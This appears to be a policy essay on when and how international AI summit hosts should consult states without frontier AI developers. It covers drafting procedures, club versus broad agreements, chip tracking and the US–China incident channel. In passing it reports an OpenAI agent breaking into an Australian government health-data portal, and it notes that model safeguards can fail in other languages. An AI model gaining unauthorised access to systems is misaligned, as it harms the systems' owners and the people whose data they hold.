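# Consulting states without frontier AI developers before international AI summits

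## How a summit commitment is made and where other states come in

At international AI summits, governments, companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence, and they usually publish a text that the governments agree to support. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea (with the United Kingdom as co-chair), France (with India) and India have each held one since, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The host government normally controls the agenda, the invitations and the drafts. Most of the governments that attend have no company at home that builds the most capable AI models, but they still endorse commitments about those models, which their citizens and public services use.

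A commitment here is any undertaking in a declaration, statement, company pledge or treaty, whether or not it is legally binding. Endorsement is a government's public agreement to be listed under a text, and it usually creates no legal duty. Consultation means asking states for views that the drafters may accept or reject. Co-drafting gives a state a share in writing the text or the power to block it.

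### Frontier and non-frontier states

The word "frontier" entered diplomatic use at the first summit. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies it to highly capable general-purpose models, and to some narrow systems that could cause harm, where these match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". A frontier state is one that hosts developers of the most capable general-purpose models, above all the United States and China. Every other state is a non-frontier state. Non-frontier states therefore include both the Gambia and the Netherlands, even though a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

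The frontier is defined by the best model of the day, so a state can drop out of the frontier group simply because its companies have fallen behind. Three states are hard to classify. The United Kingdom has Google DeepMind in London, but the laboratory belongs to an American company, Alphabet. France has Mistral AI. Both firms joined the ten governments and the EU in the statement on testing models that closed the Bletchley summit. That statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), concerned cooperation between governments and "actors developing AI within their countries". The firms' inclusion shows that other governments regarded them as serious developers in 2023, but it is not evidence that their models match the best ones now. South Korea has Naver and Samsung, which build large models of their own, and its chipmakers supply much of the memory in AI processors, which gives the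 country influence regardless of how its models rank.

It seems safest to count the United States and China as frontier states on every clause and to classify the other three clause by clause. The British government, for example, has a laboratory to supervise under a clause about testing models before release, but it may have more in common with customer states on a clause about access to computing power.

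### The summits and their endorsers

Published counts of endorsers conflict, mostly because people have counted different things on different days, and New Delhi is the clearest case. The copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade lists 87 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The Indian news agency IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), reported 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The embassy's list includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, and adding them brings the total to 89 states and two organisations. Research ICT Africa, an African policy institute, wrote of 88 signatory nations in *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance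 agenda*, which counts the two organisations as countries.

The numbers for Paris are harder to establish. Research ICT Africa gives 61 countries, while the French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a briefing from three months after the summit, gives 64 countries and international organisations. The adopted statement mentions participants from over 100 countries, and the Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* gives "over 90" besides Australia. For Seoul, the texts in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list each endorser. The dates for Geneva come from the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

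| Summit | Date | States invited or attending | Endorsers | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | The same 28 and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | The official texts name only the endorsers | Leaders: 10 states and the EU. Ministers: 27 states and the EU | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
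| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Over 100 countries | 64 countries and organisations by May 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | More than 100 countries | 89 states, the EU and IFAD by 24 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | No list of states announced by August 2026 | None yet | None announced by August 2026 |

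The countries that attended the Bletchley summit were the same ones that endorsed its text. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, stressed in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that every nation represented had signed. A host that chooses 28 guests can aim for such a result, but it is much harder to get with a hundred countries in the room. The list of endorsers also changed at Seoul, where Mexico and New Zealand joined it for the first time, while Brazil, China and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, endorsed neither of the Seoul texts.

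In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the Secretary-General had set up the year before, reported which states took part in seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. These included the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The G7 members took part in all seven. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 took part in none, most of them in the global South.

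The figure of 118 describes 2024. Of the 89 states on the New Delhi list, 61 had endorsed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts, including Bhutan, Fiji and Suriname. Subtracting 61 from 118 would not give an updated figure, because some of those 61, such as Austria and Norway, already belonged to other initiatives in the Advisory Body's sample. As of 24 February 2026, 104 UN members had still not endorsed the New Delhi text. Only 12 of Africa's 54 states had endorsed it, and Nigeria and Türkiye, which had endorsed texts at both Bletchley and Seoul, were not on the list. Since July 2026, every UN member has at least had a seat at the UN's yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

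### What each kind of commitment asks

A leaders' declaration is a political text that heads of government, or ministers in their place, adopt on behalf of their states. A single word can change what a non-frontier state takes on by endorsing one. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 27 governments, including Kenya's, recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage risks from the "design, development, deployment and use" of frontier models in their jurisdictions. Because the sentence includes "use", the Kenyan government has a role even though no Kenyan company develops such models. The next sentence concerns outside evaluations of models "developed in our jurisdictions", and Kenya has no such models to evaluate. The ministers also planned to help identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would be severe. Non-frontier states can therefore share in a judgement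 about other countries' models, provided that they have officials able to make it.

Other wording commits governments to almost nothing. At New Delhi, governments agreed to "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of AI uses that others could copy, and several more voluntary schemes. In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists without approving it. Research ICT Africa called the resulting governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin", which seems fair given the wording.

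A statement by a smaller group creates no duty for the states outside it, but it can still affect them. The ten states and the EU behind the safety testing statement of 2023 were the same ones whose leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration six months later. They did not include China or any African or Latin American state. In an annex on AI safety science, the leaders said they intended to make their technical methods compatible, perhaps build evaluations and data sets together, and develop a network "among key partners". If they succeed, a state that joins in five years will find the methods already settled. This club approach, in which a few governments agree a text first and invite others to join later, is quick, but it gives the states that join later less say.

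Some summit commitments come from companies rather than governments. At Seoul, sixteen firms, including Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models. The leaders in Seoul only noted the pledge, and it places no obligations on governments. A non-frontier state can influence the signatories mainly through its own market, by asking any company that wants to sell a model there whether it has kept the pledge.

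The host alone is responsible for a chair's summary and needs nobody's consent to issue it, which makes it useful when guests cannot agree. The UK Government issued its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) alongside the declaration that the guests had agreed. A chair's summary does not commit guests to anything, but it may describe a government's position in words that government would not have chosen. The government can then request a correction or publish its own account.

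A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and in many countries ratification requires an act of parliament. None of the four summits has produced a treaty. The closest example, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, came out of separate negotiations and opened for signature in September 2024. Under a treaty, a state without frontier models might have to pass laws, file reports or pay contributions. In return, it could hold other parties to their duties, but this would be of little use if the states with frontier models didn't join.

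### From concept note to list of endorsers

The summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host arranges the drafting. The usual sequence of steps comes from older summit diplomacy, and not every host follows all of it.

The host begins with a concept note, a few pages on the summit's purpose, themes and hoped-for results. At this stage other states can still change what the summit is about. Switzerland has reached roughly this point. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets the theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy and safe use. It lists partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches as the aim and does not mention a negotiated declaration. A state that wants a declaration, or wants to avoid one, now needs only a meeting to make its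 case.

The leaders' representatives, known as sherpas, then speak for their heads of government in the calls and meetings where the text is drafted. To take part at this stage, a state needs a place in the group, either for its own official or through a regional bloc that will share drafts and relay comments. Thematic groups can offer another route, because a foreign co-chair can influence the material before a full text exists. India set up seven of these groups for the New Delhi summit, each with an Indian chair and co-chairs from abroad. Carnegie India (2025), which ran an official preparatory event, hoped that its discussions would inform the groups' early drafts.

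The first draft, which diplomats call a zero draft, sets the order of subjects, the length given to each and, above all, the verbs. After receiving the draft, a state can still propose whole paragraphs, but it must persuade the host to add them, whereas a state whose idea is already in the draft only has to prevent its removal.

Comment rounds follow, and the best record of them comes from the EU, because its member states had to agree before the European Commission could endorse anything in their name. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the dates for the Paris summit. The Commission announced its intention to take part on 19 November 2024, and the Council authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. National officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and could also send written comments. The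 Commission presented the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. According to the Council, this version reflected the officials' feedback, although the note does not identify the changes. These governments were about as well placed as any to comment, because they had a standing working party in Brussels and the Commission brought them the drafts. Even so, they had only 17 days between the first discussion and the last. A small foreign ministry in which one official covers all of technology would struggle to consult its regulators in that time, even if the host sent it the drafts.

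The text changed slightly after the version of 4 February. The draft of 7 February, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still said that the participants had worked towards "a mapping" of existing AI governance. In the adopted statement, they instead took note of discussions in international forums. France still did the mapping, which its foreign ministry lists among the summit's results. After the revised draft of 10 February 2026, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), the drafters only corrected some spelling and grammar, removed a blank for the number of countries and filled in the list of endorsers. On this evidence, a state that speaks up in the last ten days may get a sentence changed, but cannot count on it.

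A host may finalise the text through the silence procedure, in which it circulates a version that passes unless someone objects by a set deadline. The UN General Assembly took decisions this way during the Covid-19 pandemic, allowing at least 72 hours for objections. An objection, which diplomats call breaking silence, reopens the text. The method favours large ministries, because a government that has not finished reading by the deadline counts as having agreed. How much an objection matters depends on how much the host wants unanimity. At the AI summits, governments endorse the text individually, and a host can publish it without the objector, as France did in Paris when, according to Reuters, the United States and Britain did not sign.

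At adoption, leaders or ministers approve the finished text. A state can endorse it, decline, or endorse it and publish a statement of how it interprets a disputed clause. It normally has to decide some days earlier, because its own government must approve the text first. According to the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), the EU's ambassadors had the New Delhi declaration on their agenda for 18 February, while the summit was still under way.

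Governments can still endorse a summit text after its wording is settled. On the last day of the New Delhi summit, with the text still unpublished, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, reported more than 70 signatories and said he hoped for over 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*, an AFP story carried by Arab News. A government that is still undecided at this stage may have some bargaining power over other matters, such as a place in a follow-up project, but it has to accept the wording as it stands. New Zealand did so when it joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit.

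## Deciding which commitments need wide consultation, and how early

New Zealand lost little by endorsing the Bletchley Declaration late, because the text required nothing specific of it. A state that joined an agreement on tracking AI chips a year late could lose more, because its customs officers would have to apply rules that other governments had written with their own ports in mind. No host can consult 190 governments on every sentence, however, and there is little reason to consult widely on some of them.

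### The case for asking early

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published Adan's post *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which sets out the arguments for early inclusion. She begins by arguing that as training gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, a system that three countries can build today may be within reach of thirty in a few years. An agreement among the first three will then cover only a small part of the problem. For some risks, a gap in one country's rules is enough to endanger every other country. If one country lets a developer publish a tool that helps people design biological weapons, anyone in the world can use it.

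Adan infers that most states will have to take part eventually, and that they are more likely to do so if they were included from the start. An early text may also frame the subject in a way that makes it harder to bring others in. Her example is a text about the dangers of spreading technology, which a poorer government may read as a plan to keep the technology from it. The consultations before the first Global Dialogue give this some support. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drew over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A host that relied only on researchers and companies would have misjudged the priorities of the governments whose endorsement it needed.

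Her historical examples are weaker than her reasoning. She suggests that the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement faltered because the large economies behind them had excluded other countries. But France, one of the negotiating countries, ended the investment talks in 1998 by withdrawing, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting treaty in 2012, although the EU had helped to write it. Distrust among excluded countries may have added to the pressure, but in both cases the decisive refusal came from one of the negotiating parties.

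Adan also warned that if Western governments left other states out, China would court them. Something like this has happened. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China proposed. By late November it had 37 members, most in the global South, according to The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure chip and mineral supplies, which has 26 signatories.

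Earlier invitations probably would not have prevented the split. Brazil and Indonesia both attended the Bletchley summit and still joined WAICO. The split is also only partial. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing within days of signing a Pax Silica declaration. Early inclusion may make a rival coalition less attractive, but China had its own reasons for founding one.

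The argument that these states bring useful expertise is harder to test. Adan points out that workers in the global South label much of the data that AI companies use, and that officials there face problems that richer countries rarely see, but she gives no case in which such knowledge changed a text. She also says it is unfair to shut most of the world out of decisions that will affect it deeply. This argument does not depend on whether inclusion improves the wording.

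### The case for starting with a club

A small group can usually agree sooner, which matters because AI changes quickly. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double three to six times during a two-year consultation, and a clause on testing might by then describe systems that nobody uses. It would double about once during a six-month consultation, which is what the UN held before the Global Dialogue. Speed is therefore a strong argument against slow consultation, but a much weaker one against a short consultation with a firm deadline.

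Some subjects also need secrecy. The American process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" is classified, and no government will describe an unreleased model's hacking abilities to a hundred delegations. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that whether a US–China warning line lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Still, a host can ask governments who should receive a warning, and how fast, without revealing what any warning contains.

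Advocates of clubs also expect good rules to spread. The standard example is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. Foreign companies had to comply to serve European customers, and foreign governments had a reason to pass similar laws so that personal data could flow freely from Europe. Brazil passed one in 2018 and Kenya in 2019. But the EU could offer access to a large market, and a summit declaration offers nothing comparable. For its rules to spread, a club of frontier states would probably have to offer something in return, such as chips or access to models.

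The most developed proposal for the AI summits is a compromise that favours a small group of countries. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommends two tracks. A core group of leading AI countries, joined by the main companies, would deal with the governance of advanced AI, set its own agenda and choose the hosts. A wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The suggested entry criteria for the core group include a regulatory framework as well as national AI capabilities, so a state without a frontier laboratory might qualify. States outside the core group would be consulted mainly on benefits and would have little say on which risks are tolerable, although those risks would affect them too.

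The British government seems to be considering a similar approach for its G20 presidency. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants an AI safety pact at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. An unnamed senior figure familiar with the government's discussions described the method as almost a "coalition of the willing", according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report.

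Pax Silica shows how the club approach disadvantages states that join later. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine others, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, had signed a declaration in San Francisco on securing AI supply chains. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to follow within the week. Some EU members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and would limit their freedom to regulate, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) relaying the *Financial Times*. But ten governments had already signed the text. The Netherlands was not among them, even though it is home to ASML and therefore indispensable to the AI supply chain.

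### The global minimum tax

Adan cites the global minimum tax as a case where the club approach worked. The OECD and the G20 discussed it first, and more than 130 countries eventually joined. Under the October 2021 deal, a multinational group with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on its profits in each country where it operates. If one country charges less, another country, normally the one where the group has its headquarters, can collect the difference. A tax haven therefore gains little by staying outside, which helps explain why so many jurisdictions joined.

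Between 2013 and 2015, the OECD members and the other G20 states wrote a first package of rules against tax avoidance. In 2016 they opened the talks to any jurisdiction that promised to apply the package, so the newcomers had a formally equal voice when work on the minimum tax began. In October 2021, 136 of the 140 members accepted the deal, but Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not. Two years later, the African states proposed that work begin on a UN tax convention, and a committee of the UN General Assembly approved the proposal by 125 votes to 48. Governments are due to finish negotiating the convention in 2027.

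Late inclusion explains part of that vote. The UN Secretary-General's 2023 report on tax cooperation described obstacles that kept developing countries from playing a real part in setting the agenda at the OECD. To join, newcomers also had to promise to apply standards they had not written. But developing countries wanted an intergovernmental tax body before the minimum tax existed. They asked for one at the UN's 2015 financing conference in Addis Ababa, and richer states refused.

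Brazil, India and South Africa had taken part since 2013 as members of the G20, yet all three voted for the UN process. Their votes are the best evidence that late inclusion was not the only reason countries supported it. Many developing countries disliked the deal's terms as well as the way it was made. The African Tax Administration Forum, which advises African revenue authorities, had wanted a minimum rate of at least 20%. The rules also gave headquarters countries, most of them rich, the first claim on extra revenue unless the low-tax country introduced its own top-up tax. Late inclusion probably gave the UN campaign a complaint that many governments could share, but the division of the money would probably have caused a dispute in any case.

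The United States, the tax deal's most powerful participant, has since caused it more trouble than the countries that joined late. In January 2026 the members agreed to exempt corporate groups with American parent companies from the main cross-border rules. The United States would have had the same objections even if the members had consulted a hundred more governments in 2013.

### Depth and breadth

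Political scientists have studied for decades the trade-off between an agreement's depth, meaning how much it requires states to change what they do, and its breadth, meaning how many states join. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) models states that want different amounts of cooperation but have to follow a common policy. In the model, reluctant states that join at the start lower the common level of cooperation. If the keen states instead begin alone and admit others only as those come to want something close to the existing level, the group ends up with deeper cooperation than if the same members had all joined at once.

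Suppose five states will accept restraint on their AI developers up to levels of 10, 8, 4, 3 and 2. A uniform rule can be no stricter than its most reluctant member will accept. States outside the agreement impose no restraint, so the total is the sum of what the members impose.

| Arrangement | Level | Total restraint |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all five | 2 each | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| One rule for the four most willing | 3 each | 4 × 3 = 12 |
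| One rule for the three most willing | 4 each | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| One rule for the two most willing | 8 each | 2 × 8 = 16 |
| The most willing state alone | 10 | 10 |
| All five, each at its own maximum | 10, 8, 4, 3 and 2 | 27 |

As long as everyone must follow the same rule, the club of two does best. If the third state later accepted a level of 8, the club could admit it and reach 24. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had this growth path in mind.

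The last row summarizes Gilligan's reply, *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). The trade-off comes from the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If an agreement lets obligations differ, a reluctant state can join with weaker obligations without lowering everyone else's, so adding members no longer makes the agreement shallower. Many agreements do this, for instance by setting separate targets or longer deadlines for poorer members.

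To reach 27, however, the drafters have to know each state's maximum. They can ask during consultation, but a government that expects to be bound by its answer has a reason to understate what it could accept. If the second state claimed a maximum of 4 instead of 8, the total would fall to 23, possibly without anyone else noticing. Drafters would benefit from checking each state's answer against what it already does under its own law.

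The sum is also misleading when a single gap can undo everyone's effort, as with the biological design tools that worry Adan. The lowest level in any state then matters most. By that measure, the club of two scores zero because the three states outside it do nothing, while the rule for all five and the tailored version each score 2. Against this kind of risk, a shallow agreement that includes every state can be worth more than a deep one among allies, and money is best spent raising the capacity of the weakest member.

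*Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (Bernauer and colleagues, 2013) tested for the trade-off in data on more than 200 global environmental agreements. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect. Treaties that provided assistance had clearly higher participation, and dispute settlement procedures also tended to raise it. In the invented example, aid that lifted the two most reluctant states from 3 and 2 to 4 would let all five follow a rule at level 4, for a total of 20, which is more than the club of two achieves.

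These results come from environmental treaties that governments managed to conclude, and ratifying a treaty is a more serious step than endorsing a summit text. Still, they suggest that a host should ask other governments what help they would need to comply, and should not assume that inspections will deter them from joining.

### Three questions about a proposed commitment

The models imply that the choice between a club and wide consultation depends on the commitment, so a host could ask of each draft clause whose conduct it limits, whose cooperation it needs to work, and who is harmed if it fails.

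If a clause limits what a non-frontier state may do, or needs that state's officials to carry it out, the host should consult its government before drafting begins, because a state that dislikes the finished design can decline to apply it. If a state only bears the harm, there is still good reason to ask it which harms the clause should prevent and who should be told when something goes wrong. The host can ask these questions once there is a draft, provided there is still time to change it. When the same few governments are limited by the clause, needed to carry it out and exposed to the harm, the others need little more than a briefing.

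A commitment to test models before release mainly limits developers in frontier states. The United States already has a voluntary framework, set up by an executive order in June 2026, under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to models before release. Five companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also have testing agreements with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These tests need the developers, their governments and a few specialists, so a small group can reasonably design the technical methods.

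A fault that testers miss may cause harm in any country. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack when asked in English might help when asked in Swahili or Bengali, and a government whose people speak those languages is well placed to point this out. It may also use the model in hospitals or courts that the testers never considered. States without frontier developers therefore ought to be consulted early on what the tests should cover and whether they will see the results. Consulting all of them on how to score a particular benchmark would add little.

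Chip tracking aims to show where advanced AI chips are, so that buyers cannot quietly move them to places where export rules forbid them. A tracking scheme can follow the paperwork from factory to data centre. It can also make the chip respond to a signed message from a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server.

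A scheme like this cannot work without non-frontier states, because the chips pass through their ports and end up in their data centres. The US government seems to have recognised this. Tanner and colleagues describe its planned platform for certifying and speeding up shipments of chips and critical minerals. It plans to pilot the platform with Panama's ports and customs authorities, then extend it to other Pax Silica economies if the pilot succeeds. Panama hosts no frontier developer, but its customs officers will know where false declarations get through.

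The scheme also limits what these states and their companies can do with equipment they have paid for. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The owner of a data centre in a third country may lose customers as a result. Of the three commitments considered here, chip tracking most needs consultation before drafting. The drafters should first consult transit states, chipmaking states and states with large data centres, because small states outside these groups have much less to tell them.

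Suppose governments agreed to a one-year pause on training models above a certain size. This training is highly concentrated in a few countries. The UN panel found that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other states together have the remaining 10%.

The toy example assumed that the most willing states form the club. For a pause, the United States and China, whose restraint would count most, may be among the least willing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. A coalition without both countries, however sincere, could cover only a tenth of the computing power, and no amount of consultation with other states would make up for that.

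If the two frontier states did agree to a pause, they would soon need help from other governments, because developers could move their training runs to data centres in third countries, which would have to allow checks. A failed pause could harm every state, and a successful one would also have drawbacks, such as a longer wait for a health ministry that needs a better model. These are reasons to consult widely on how inspectors would verify the pause, which uses it would exempt and what would end it. But the frontier states would have to settle the starting date in private, because developers who heard that a pause was coming could rush to begin large training runs before it.

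### Commitments that frontier states make alone

In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the first session in the United States in September. The two governments then announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", whereas China's State Council said "in November 2026" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

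The leaders discussed AI again in November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump spoke of "joint guardrails, the two of us" but announced no details.

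The formal dialogue was to meet separately, and both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). That report came out before the date, and whether the session took place remains unconfirmed. There is no public sign that either government consulted or briefed third states about the dialogue, though they may well have spoken privately to allies.

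A warning line limits only what the two governments do, and they can run it without anyone's help, so they were entitled to set it up alone. They also had a practical reason to do so, since a wider negotiation might have produced no line at all. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of September might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

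AI agents can also harm states outside the US–China channel. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health data. Triolo expects the channel to cover agents that gain unauthorised access to systems in either country. If it keeps to that scope, a break-in in Australia would not trigger a notice, and Australia would not receive one if it did. The two governments have not yet defined an "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether it would include a stolen model or a market crash. Other states have a clear interest in that definition and in a rule for passing warnings on, and they could be consulted on both without seeing anything secret.

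The case for consulting states without frontier developers will grow if the US-China dialogue moves on to testing. Bessent said he expected the November talks to include an exchange of best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Because the two countries host most of the leading developers, an agreement between them could become the working standard for everyone who buys those developers' models, even if no other government had seen a draft.

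Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed topics for the November China-US AI dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* and wrote that more countries' voices should be heard, but did not say how. As a modest start, the two governments could publish their draft definition of an incident and give other states a few weeks to comment.

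## Choosing which states to consult and equipping them to answer

If Washington and Beijing published a draft definition of an AI incident, they would still have to decide which governments to ask for comments and how much help to give them. For each clause, a summit host can list the states that have something the clause depends on or puts at risk. Wealth and population are poor guides to which states belong on the list, as Panama's importance to chip tracking shows.

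### A map of stakes

| Stake | Examples | What these states can offer | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying chips, equipment or minerals | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Chile | Knowledge of the supply chain, export records | Export licences |
| Hosting data centres | United Arab Emirates, Malaysia, Norway | Access for inspectors, records of who rents computing power | Land, electricity and permits |
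| Large market with regulators | EU members, Brazil, India | Enforcement, evidence from complaints | Permission to sell or operate |
| Testing institute | Japan, Singapore, Canada | Methods, staff, test results in more languages | Recognition of other governments' tests |
| Mainly using AI | Togo, Fiji, Suriname | Reports of failures in clinics, schools and banks | Endorsement, votes at the UN |

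States in the same row can differ widely in influence. Tanner and colleagues list the Netherlands, Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan among the partners that joined Pax Silica in June 2026. The Dutch government can block exports of ASML's machines, whereas a mining country usually competes with others that sell the same mineral.

States that host data centres have become more important since 2025. In May of that year, American and Emirati companies announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts. Two months later, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips, so its trade officials now collect information that a chip-tracking scheme would need.

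Regulators in large markets can act without waiting for a summit. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. But states that buy AI also depend on their suppliers. According to Tanner and colleagues, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. A government worried about losing access may be reluctant to criticise an American draft in public.

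A state with a testing institute has staff who can argue about technical wording. In 2025 Singapore's institute and its partners abroad published tests of how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. States that mainly use AI have less technical evidence to offer, but they may have seen related problems before. Podar, Baffour and colleagues give the example of mobile money in Kenya in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by the youth advocacy group Encode. Mobile money lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty but also exposed users to new kinds of fraud and opaque pricing. Officials who dealt with those problems could say something useful about AI agents that make payments.

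Many states belong in several rows. South Korea, for example, supplies memory chips, has had a general AI law in force since January 2026 and runs a testing institute. The host will also misjudge what some states have at stake, so it should publish its map and let governments correct it before deciding whom to meet.

### Four ways to choose

An open invitation to every state favours governments that have an official free to answer it. By early February 2026, over 40 countries had joined the early consultations for the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting of diplomats in New York. The roughly 150 UN members that had not yet joined may have been content, uninterested or too short of staff to respond.

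A host can find out which kinds of government did not reply by comparing the replies with the invitation list by region, income and stake, and can then telephone some of those governments to ask why. Podar and colleagues suggest that countries in the global South may have missed earlier AI summits because they were not invited, lacked staff and money, or found that the agenda neglected their concerns. They offer no data on how common each reason was, but the distinction is still useful, since money will not help a government that stayed away because of the agenda. Podar and colleagues also propose consulting absent governments after a summit, which could improve the next agenda but comes too late to change the text just adopted.

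Working through regional groups saves a host many separate conversations. The African Union has 55 members, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) 11 and the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) 15. The Group of 77 (G77), through which developing countries negotiate at the UN, has 134. A host that wrote only to these four would miss Türkiye and Ukraine, which belong to none of them. It might also miss governments that a group has suspended, such as Madagascar's, which the African Union suspended after the October 2025 coup. The G77 normally speaks at the UN as "the Group of 77 and China", so if a host treats its reply as the view of non-frontier states, China, one of the two main frontier states, will have helped write that view.

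Groups can also hide disagreement. Klöck, Baatz and Wendler point out in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations* (2025) that a coalition's position is a compromise that may be far from what some members want. Members with more staff also tend to have more say in it. A host can ask the secretariat which governments commented on the group's reply and whether any objected. It should also send its questions directly to capitals, so that a dissenting government has another way to answer.

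A regional body can usually speak for its members, but it can seldom bind them. The EU is the main exception because it can conclude treaties that bind its members in areas where they have given it that power. African heads of state can adopt a common position, but an African Union treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The African Union's convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in Malabo in 2014, did not take effect until the fifteenth country ratified it in 2023. ASEAN decides by consensus, and its 2024 guide to AI governance is voluntary. CARICOM coordinates its members' foreign policies, but their own parliaments must pass any laws that a commitment requires. The G77 has no founding treaty, and its members can depart from a joint statement. A host can treat a group's reply as good evidence of what most members would accept, but should count an endorsement only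 when it comes from a government.

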